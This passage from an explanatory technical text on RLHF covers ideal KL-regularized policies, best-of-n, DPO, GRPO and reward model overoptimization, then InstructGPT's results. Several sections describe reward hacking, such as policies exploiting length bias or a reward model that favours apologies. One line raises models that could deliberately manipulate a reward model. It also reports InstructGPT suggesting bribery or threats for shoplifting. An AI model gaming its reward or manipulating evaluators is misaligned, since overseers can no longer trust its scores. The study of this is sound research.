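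$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes β log *Z* − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best policy. Its probabilities are those of the starting model, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled to sum to one.

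Suppose the starting model gives only two answers to a prompt, a worse one 90% of the time and a better one 10% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 1. At β = 0.5 the better answer's probability is multiplied by e², or 7.4, which gives 0.74 against 0.90 for the other. After rescaling, its probability is 0.74/1.64, or 45%. Smaller values of β move the policy further:

| β | Factor for the better answer | Its probability in the ideal policy | KL divergence from the starting model (nats) |
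|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 94% | 1.96 |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ | nearly 100% | 2.30 |

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones.

Adding the same number to every reward changes nothing, because *Z* absorbs it. This suits a reward model whose scores are meaningful only as differences. The starting model still affects the result. At β = 0.2, an answer that the starting model is a million times less likely to give than another must score about 2.8 points higher to become equally likely.

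With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the ideal policy would almost always choose an answer that scored one point higher than the alternatives. Training probably stopped well before the model reached that policy, so the length of training and the size of the updates can limit the policy's drift as much as β does.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that the penalty both guards against unreliable scores and preserves variety. Without it, the ideal policy would always give the single highest-scoring answer.

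Developers can't calculate π\* directly, because *Z* is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens. PPO avoids the sum by using sampled answers to move the model toward π\*.

### Best-of-n sampling

The reward model can also improve answers without further training the policy. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model generates *n* answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues used 4, 16 or 64 answers, and this worked better than reinforcement learning. However, each request requires *n* times as much generation, plus the scoring. Developers can do this extra work during training instead by fine-tuning the model on the highest-scoring answers, as Meta did with Llama 2.

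Picking the best of several samples changes the distribution of answers, so best-of-*n* also has a KL divergence from the starting model. Researchers had long used the formula

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The derivation uses *u*, the fraction of the starting model's answers that have a lower reward than a given answer. The density of *u* is 1 for a single sample and *n u*^(*n*−1) for the best of *n* samples. Averaging the logarithm of the latter density over the selected answers gives the formula.

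The argument assumes that no two samples are the same. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that in general the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when repeated answers are very unlikely, as they usually are for answers a paragraph long.

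They also proved that an answer chosen this way can beat a single fresh sample, as judged by the same reward model, at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, because each of *n* + 1 independent samples is equally likely to be the best. The last column below applies the method to the two answers that start at 90% and 10%.

| *n* | Upper bound on KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible win rate against one sample | Chance of getting the better of the two answers |
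|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 34% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 81% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% | 99.9% |

Best-of-*n* sampling gets most of its benefit at small values of *n*. Reaching a KL divergence of 10 nats from the original policy would take about 60,000 samples per request, whereas reinforcement learning can move a policy that far without adding computation to each answer. Best-of-*n* is therefore practical for moderate improvements, and the computation it requires also limits how far developers can optimize against a flawed reward model.

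### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to use the ideal solution without computing *Z*, which they called direct preference optimization (DPO). They began by rearranging the formula for π\* to give the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any reward can therefore be expressed through the policy that would be ideal for it. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they have the same *Z*(*x*), and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Replacing π\* with the policy in training gives a loss for each comparison, where *y*_w is the answer the labeler preferred and *y*_l the other one:

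$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

This is the reward model's loss from before, with β times the log of a probability ratio in place of the score. Developers can minimize it by ordinary supervised training on the labelers' comparisons. They don't need a separate reward model or a value function, and the policy doesn't have to generate anything during training.

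At the start, the policy and the frozen model are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the implied chance of preferring either answer is 50%. Suppose labelers choose the accurate moon answer, A, over the balloon answer, B, 69% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.8. With β = 0.1, the policy must raise the odds of A relative to B by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000. If each answer has 25 tokens, the policy can do this by making every token of A 17% more probable and every token of B 15% less probable.

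Each update is larger when the policy's implied ranking of the two answers is wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. In their experiments on controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue, DPO did at least as well as PPO. The largest models they tested had 6 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show how the methods compare at larger scale.

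The loss depends on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so training can reduce it by making both less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. The lost probability goes to other answers, which labelers may never have compared.

### Fixed comparisons and fresh answers

PPO and DPO have the same ideal solution if the Bradley-Terry model holds and there is unlimited data. With limited data, they can produce different policies. PPO keeps generating answers with the current policy and scoring them, so it can penalize new mistakes as they appear, provided that the reward model gives them low scores. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, often between answers from an older model. If the policy starts making an error that does not appear in that set, the data does not directly correct it.

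*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the disadvantage of fixed data in terms of coverage, which is how well the policy that generated the answers samples the kinds of answer the ideal policy would favor. If the best kind of answer appears once in a thousand samples, most comparisons contain no information about it. After one round of training it appears more often, so the next batch of comparisons is more informative, and so on.

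For a simplified class of policies, Kim and colleagues proved that a method restricted to the starting model's answers can need on the order of *C*/ε² comparisons to reduce its error to ε, where *C* reflects how poor the coverage is. DPO with a new batch of answers from the current policy in each round needs about *C* log(1/ε). Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as much data with the restricted method, but only a fixed additional amount with DPO on new batches. The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that batches exceed a minimum size, and developers can't count on either. In experiments with language models, though, DPO on fresh answers also outperformed the fixed-data version.

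People are slow to label new answers, so online versions of DPO often use another AI model as the judge. Kim and colleagues caution that a model trained repeatedly on one judge's preferences can overfit to them. Online DPO can therefore reintroduce much of the problem of a flawed reward model, and it again requires computing power to generate answers during training. Fixed-data DPO remains attractive when developers already have good comparisons and limited computing power.

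### Dropping the value function

Like PPO, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) trains the policy on answers it has newly generated, but it doesn't use a value function. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. If four answers score 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.7 and their advantages are 0.5, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.4. The usual version then divides these by the group's standard deviation, here 0.42, to get 1.18, 0.47, −0.71 and −0.94. Removing the value function leaves developers with one less large network to train, but it also means that every token in an answer receives the same advantage, whereas a value function can help locate the words that lowered the score.

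Dividing by the standard deviation can cause problems when the scores are noisy. Suppose four equally good answers score 1.21, 1.20, 1.20 and 1.19. Their standard deviation is so small that the first answer gets an advantage of 1.22 and the last gets −1.22, so meaningless differences influence training as much as real ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that amplifying unreliable scores in this way contributes to unstable training and to policies that exploit the reward model.

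An experiment supports leaving the division out. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an account of how a team at Amazon trained an open model, compares two training runs on web search that differed only in whether they used the division. Another model judged the results. The run without the division did better at every matched test, scoring between 55.8 and 64.8 on held-out questions, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 for the other.

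Some developers also drop the KL penalty. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five training runs without one, with rewards from sources such as checks on whether an agent had met a task's requirements. The case for a penalty is stronger with a learned reward model. In a small test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a learned reward, *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) found that the KL divergence under GRPO with no penalty kept rising, from about 0.25 to 0.74 over 400 iterations, while under PPO it leveled off at around 0.43. The rising divergence means that the GRPO policy was still moving away from the reference model when the run ended, though it doesn't prove that the answers got worse.

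### Where preference training sits now

In modern recipes, the stage at which preference training happens depends on the method. According to *WildTrace* (2026), DPO typically follows supervised fine-tuning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a recipe for open models with 7 and 13 billion parameters that still uses PPO. It trains the models on preferences with DPO, then on automatically checked tasks with PPO. PPO's value function is still initialized from a reward model.

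*Olmo 3* (2025), on a later model in the same family, supports using DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks gave better results when it started from a model that had gone through DPO than from one with supervised fine-tuning alone. Fine-tuning on just the preferred answers from the DPO data lowered performance on every task the developers evaluated, so the benefit came from the contrast between better and worse answers.

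Other developers put preference training last and use GRPO. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a first stage of reinforcement learning on 21 kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and safety, followed by a stage for software engineering and a final stage of RLHF. The reward model in the final stage is a large language model trained on human preference data to judge answers according to written principles. NVIDIA also used this reward model in the first stage, so some preference training happened earlier.

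The Amazon recipe has eight stages and ends with RLHF. Chang and colleagues explain this order by how easily a policy can exploit each reward. Tests of code and mathematics are hard to exploit, so most of the training against them comes early. A learned reward model is easier to exploit, and placing it last shortens how long the policy trains against it. They chose GRPO over DPO for this stage because they wanted the reward to apply to the policy's own answers. They say that some of their conclusions come from experience rather than controlled tests.

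For this stage, the team took 75,815 prompts from an existing preference dataset, discarded its answers and labels, and collected no new comparisons. A publicly available reward model scored the policy's answers, with a penalty for excessive length. Another AI model then judged the policy's answers against a fixed set from an older GPT-4. The policy's win rate rose from 83% to 89% on hard prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing. Scores on the other benchmarks the team monitored changed by no more than 1.3 points.

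The results depended a good deal on the choice of prompts. When Chang and colleagues tried prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They concluded that the reward model could not score those more complex requests reliably. They also noted that even on the prompts they kept, a higher score did not always mean a better answer.

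## When the reward keeps rising but the answers get worse

The Amazon team observed that a higher score did not always mean a better answer, and this is a general problem. A reward model only approximates the judgments of the people who labeled its training data. When developers optimize against it, its scores almost always rise, and at first the answers usually improve too. Past some point the answers stop improving, and they can end up worse than before training while the scores keep rising. Researchers call this overoptimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

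### How selection finds the reward model's errors

Suppose the quality of a model's answers to a prompt follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is the quality plus an independent random error with the same distribution. A developer samples *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A high score can come from high quality or a large positive error, and on average the two contribute equally to the winner's score. That score averages 2.50 with 16 samples and 4.58 with 1,000, so the winner's average error grows from 1.25 to 2.29.

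Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for bell curves. If an answer scores *s* points above average, its expected advantage in quality is

$$s \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

The answers are not as good as their scores indicate, but a higher score still means a better answer on average, so noise of this kind can't explain why answers get worse as the reward rises.

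Rare, large errors in the reward model can make answers worse even as the reward rises. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 has a quality of −2 but contains a quirk that makes the reward model score it above all the others. A single sample will almost never be one of these answers, but a large batch usually includes one, and it is always selected because it has the highest score.

| Answers sampled | Winner's score, noise only | Winner's quality, noise only | Chance that a quirky answer wins | Winner's quality, quirky answers included |
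|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.4% | 0.72 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.6% | 1.20 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 6.2% | 1.43 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 23% | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 63% | −0.42 |

Quality peaks at around 64 samples in the last column, and by 1,000 the developer would do better to pick an answer at random. Reinforcement learning can cause the same decline without relying on chance to produce a quirk each time, because once a quirk has earned a high reward, training makes it more common.

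### The decline as people judged it

Stiennon and colleagues used human labelers to measure this effect in summarization. They trained several policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies moved much farther than others from the fine-tuned model. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

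The most heavily optimized policy with published output had a KL divergence of 250 nats, compared with 14 and 18 for the two final policies. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of posts about a broken refrigerator and a layoff used the same misspelled phrase, and many of its summaries ended with pleas for help. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

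The reward model was still a better target than ROUGE, a standard automatic measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a human-written one. When the researchers picked the best of up to 2,048 summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they picked with their reward models.

### A large reward model in place of people

Mapping such curves in detail would take far more human judgments than most projects can collect. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for people and called it the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

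They expressed the gold score as a function of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With the starting score set to zero, the curves that fit best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α reflects the initial gain and β how quickly it erodes, and each method has its own values for both. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, and the gain is back to zero at 25 nats. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

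Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples.

Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the proxy's size while β fell smoothly, so the formula gives a larger proxy a higher peak gold score, reached farther into optimization. More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients followed no clear pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially.

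A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion parameters because it started out better, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to achieve the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores. Stiennon and colleagues had found something similar with human judges, who rated summaries from the two methods about equally good at equal reward.

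The gold model makes mistakes of its own, and the experiment counts them as correct. In one published example, the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it scored a description of a tornado highest, which the gold model scored much lower than the sponge. But out of 30,000, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was a sentence about potholes, and the gold model scored that above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves leave out the gap between what labelers choose and what people want. They also warn that the curves might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

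### Experiments with newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took up the open question of how much data helps. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion, and their largest dataset has 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of samples at which best-of-*n* scored highest on the gold model. That peak grew roughly as the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons.

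This growth is very slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log *M*) by only 40%, and then doubling the data adds less than 3%. The formula fit far better than growth proportional to *M* or √*M*, but for the smallest proxy it was almost indistinguishable from growth proportional to log *M*.

The accompanying theory also suggests how far to optimize. In a simplified model where answer quality follows a bell curve, the largest possible gain is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence or of roughly log *M*, whichever is smaller. The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling a large limit requires roughly squaring that number. The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, 300 comparisons at a time, so it can't separate the benefit of more labels from that of more varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues also used no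 human labels and trained no policies, so the formula is a guide to reward models that they haven't tested in RLHF.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's reinforcement learning curve also fits methods in the DPO family when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. Reward models that grade individual steps of reasoning are vulnerable too. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), policies trained on such grades earned nearly perfect scores while the accuracy of their answers stagnated, and part of the reward increase came from style.

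### Length as a shortcut

A reward model's bias toward length is often the easiest quirk for a policy to exploit. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then checked whether their larger reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit made the summary longer, it did so 89% of the time, the same rate as human judges. When the edit made the summary shorter, human judges preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher 63% or 66% of the time (the paper reports both figures).

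In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain from RLHF comes from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three datasets, including WebGPT's human comparisons, where the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. They then grouped answers of similar length and compared rewards before and after training within each group. On the WebGPT data, the gain within groups was only 2% of the total increase in reward, compared with 27% on a dataset of conversations and 53% on one of technical questions. The 2% figure is shaky because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths, but a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept answers shorter, still gave only 15%.

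Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the fine-tuned model's answers 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. Any preference these judges have for long answers can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight samples produced longer answers than the length formula did but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty blocked easy ways of adding length, such as repetition, and pushed the policy toward more descriptive answers.

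In the WebGPT data, labelers slightly preferred longer answers, choosing them 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Most comparisons were hard for the model to learn from, and the few it predicted confidently were mostly ones where the longer answer had won. When it was confidently wrong, the shorter answer had usually won.

No remedy that Singhal and colleagues tried worked on all three of their datasets. One was to balance the preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On technical questions, this made the policy's answers shorter, and they beat ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. On the WebGPT data, the resulting reward model was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. Subtracting a penalty for length made training fail on two of the three datasets.

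Other surface features can cause the same problem. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy apologized more and more until training collapsed.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues found that it works much like stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold score, though the researchers cautioned that this might depend on other training settings. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty on the WebGPT data, the average answer length fell to 120 tokens, but AI judges preferred these answers to those from ordinary PPO only 45% of the time.

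Stopping training early takes little effort, but developers can't tell from the reward when to stop, because it is still rising when answer quality peaks. They need a separate measure, such as having people compare answers from several stages of training.

Limiting KL divergence also offers no protection in one theoretical case. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as true quality plus an error. If the error's distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence with no improvement in quality.

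A policy can raise its average reward with little KL divergence from the starting model by very rarely producing answers that are vastly overrated. Suppose that answers with a reward of about a million have a probability of 10⁻¹² under the starting model. A policy that raises this probability to 10⁻⁵ adds 10 points to its average reward. The KL divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which it increased, 10⁻⁵ × log 10⁷, or 0.00016 nats. If the chance of a reward above *t* instead fell as e^(−*t*), the same 10-point gain would require about 10 nats.

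When errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, the best policy's true quality rises without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided that quality has no ceiling. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring nonsense found a string so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and only about 0.02 to the average reward. The theorem for heavy-tailed errors shows only that bad policies exist, not that training would find them. But real errors are probably related to quality, as with length, so the reassuring light-tailed result doesn't strictly apply to them. Capping the reward removes the heavy-tailed case.

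### Several reward models at once

If five reward models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one of them should get an ordinary score from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. As the reward, they used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. As in Gao's experiment, a larger reward model replaced human judges, but in some runs they flipped a quarter of its labels to imitate human disagreement.

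With best-of-*n*, both rules prevented any decline in the gold score up to 12,500 samples. The final score was about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean and about 75% higher when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the gold score still declined under a plain average, because one badly mistaken model can raise the average. With PPO, the ensembles reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score.

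Running five reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one model three output layers instead and got gold scores similar to those of three separate models.

Ensembles can't help with mistakes that all their members share. If the comparisons favor long answers, five models trained on them will probably all overrate length, so disagreement between them won't reveal the mistake. A 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues is subtitled "Reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

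### Fresh comparisons

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model, so that labelers see a quirk as it spreads and can choose answers without it. Skipping this step produced the Pong player that never tried to score. Stiennon and colleagues trained their final reward model partly on more than 8,000 pairs of summaries from policies optimized against its predecessor, though they also improved the training settings and cleaned the data.

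Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a policy covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and that α and β stay the same. The final gold score is then higher by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Going from one round to two adds 0.69β*d*, and going from two to four adds the same amount again. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes experiments by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining slowed overoptimization but helped less with each round, which fits this pattern. The formula can't hold for very large *k*, and retraining doesn't reduce the ordinary noise that lowers α.

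New human labels are slow to collect, so *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes updating the reward model during training with information from the policy's internal states, which differ between normal answers and ones that exploit the reward. This could catch a sudden increase in apologies sooner than a new round of labeling would. But it can't replace the labelers' judgment of which answers are better, and collecting more comparisons from them won't correct a mistake they keep making.

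## Instruction following: how InstructGPT was trained and what it showed

InstructGPT showed that moderate optimization against a reward model can greatly improve a language model's responses to everyday requests, even though the reward model has flaws that a policy can exploit. In January 2022, OpenAI made models of this kind the default on its API, the service through which other companies use its models. This was the company's first use of its alignment research in a product.

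### The prompts and the models

Customers seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to write the first training prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, some included worked examples, and others were based on uses that customers had described when applying for access. OpenAI trained a first model on labelers' demonstrations, released it for testing in early 2021, and collected the prompts that customers typed into the Playground, a web page for trying its models. The researchers kept at most 200 prompts per customer and used different customers for training and testing.

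| Stage | Training prompts from labelers | Training prompts from customers | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A demonstration |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of several answers |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

In about 46% of their prompts, customers asked for a new piece of text, such as a story about a bear that makes friends with a seal. Another 12% were general questions, 11% were requests for ideas, 8% were conversations, and only 4% were requests for a summary. More than 96% of the dataset was in English.

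The researchers trained policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, all against the same reward model. They compared InstructGPT with plain GPT-3, with a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and with "few-shot" GPT-3, which was given worked examples before each request. Two of the researchers each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 to find good examples, and the team used the set that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score.

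### What the labelers preferred

Most evaluations measured how often labelers preferred a model's answer to the 175-billion-parameter supervised model's answer. By this measure, they preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. When labelers compared the largest models directly, they chose InstructGPT over GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time and over few-shot GPT-3 71 ± 4% of the time.

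The 85% figure partly reflects GPT-3's tendency to continue a request instead of answering it, which worked examples help to correct. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model 73% of the time, which is a better measure of what the comparisons added. Some of this advantage could still come from training on more relevant requests rather than from the training method, because labelers wrote most of the prompts for the demonstrations, while customers wrote most of those for the later stages and all of those in this test.

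Prompts written for an instruction-following model could also put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so Ouyang and colleagues repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were similar, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before. Labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79%. The FLAN and T0 models both did slightly worse than the model trained on about 13,000 demonstrations. Public datasets favor tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and questions with short answers, but those made up only about 18% of what customers asked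 for, while writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

### Invented facts, toxicity and bias

On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarizing a document, InstructGPT invented facts in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Comparisons are well suited to reducing this kind of error because labelers can check the answers against the prompt.

Results on general knowledge are harder to interpret. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions on which models often repeat common misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, though elsewhere they call the improvement in human ratings small but significant. They also acknowledge that the automatic version of the test overstated the gains. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

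InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but only when the prompt asked for polite and respectful text. Without that instruction, the largest versions of the two models had nearly the same average toxicity on an automatic scorer, 0.234 for InstructGPT and 0.231 for GPT-3. When the prompt asked for offensive text, InstructGPT was much more toxic, at 0.400 compared with 0.285. The training had made the model better at following instructions about toxicity, whether they asked for less of it or more.

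Two tests of social bias showed no improvement. The tests use pairs of sentences that differ in, for example, whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and a model counts as unbiased if it assigns both the same probability. Asking InstructGPT to be respectful made its scores worse. But this measure can't distinguish stereotyping from general confidence, and the researchers noted that the model seemed more certain of its choices whether or not they were stereotypical.

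### The alignment tax

Training a model to do what people want can make it worse at other tasks, an effect researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a high tax would give developers a reason to use models without this training. Plain PPO did make the models worse at some other tasks. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples.

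| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Plain PPO | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC (a series of questions about a passage) | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| DROP (questions that require counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

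Mixing ordinary text into InstructGPT's training recovered all of the loss on the first three benchmarks and about three-quarters of it on the other two. It helped less when the prompt had no worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, plain PPO 13.1 and InstructGPT 15.2. The supervised model scored 15.8, so much of the loss probably came from imitating demonstrations. Some of it may also come from style, because the scoring penalizes extra words and these models had learned to write fuller answers.

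Adding the ordinary text doubled the training time, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that it could bring back undesirable behavior from the pretraining data. On the automatic version of TruthfulQA, plain PPO gave true and informative answers 75% of the time and InstructGPT 69%. The added text also protected benchmark scores less as training continued. When the researchers trained the smallest model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

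All this training took little computing power compared with pretraining. GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at a quadrillion operations per second. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and the reinforcement learning run took 60, or 1.6% of the pretraining total. Because labelers preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, the researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks, more of this training was a better investment than larger models.

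### Failures that came from the feedback

When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer but many theories, and attributed some of them to unnamed experts. Ouyang and colleagues think it accepted false premises because few of the training prompts contained any. Under the instructions for the final evaluation, an answer should reject a false premise instead of calling the matter unclear, but labelers can't teach a model to do this with so few examples.

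The researchers linked InstructGPT's hedging to rewarding humility, and it hedged even on simple questions. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. A reward model that learns to score cautious phrasing highly will tend to do so even where the answer is obvious. The reply about socks contains the same cautious phrasing, which suggests that a model can learn to sound careful without learning to recognize nonsensical questions.

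InstructGPT also usually complied with harmful requests. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 responded with a list of similar questions, while InstructGPT suggested switching bar codes and bribing or threatening an employee. This fits the training instructions, which put helpfulness ahead of avoiding harm, although the final evaluation reversed that order. The researchers left refusals for later because whether a model should refuse depends on how a customer uses it, and a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests.

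Requests with several requirements were another weakness, such as one for ten movies made in the 1930s and set in France.

### Instructions that labelers had rarely covered

Ouyang and colleagues suggested that InstructGPT had learned to follow instructions in general, including in areas where it had received very little feedback. They based this on a few examples in other languages and in code. When given a French request for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 produced more writing prompts. InstructGPT also wrote the story when the request was in Swedish, but mostly in English, keeping the Swedish word for frog. Its explanation of a piece of code was relevant but not quite correct.

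The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behavior and didn't measure how often it occurred. GPT-3 could already do such tasks with careful prompting, so the examples show at most that instruction following had extended to tasks the model already had some ability to do. This would still be valuable, because people can't supply feedback on every kind of task.

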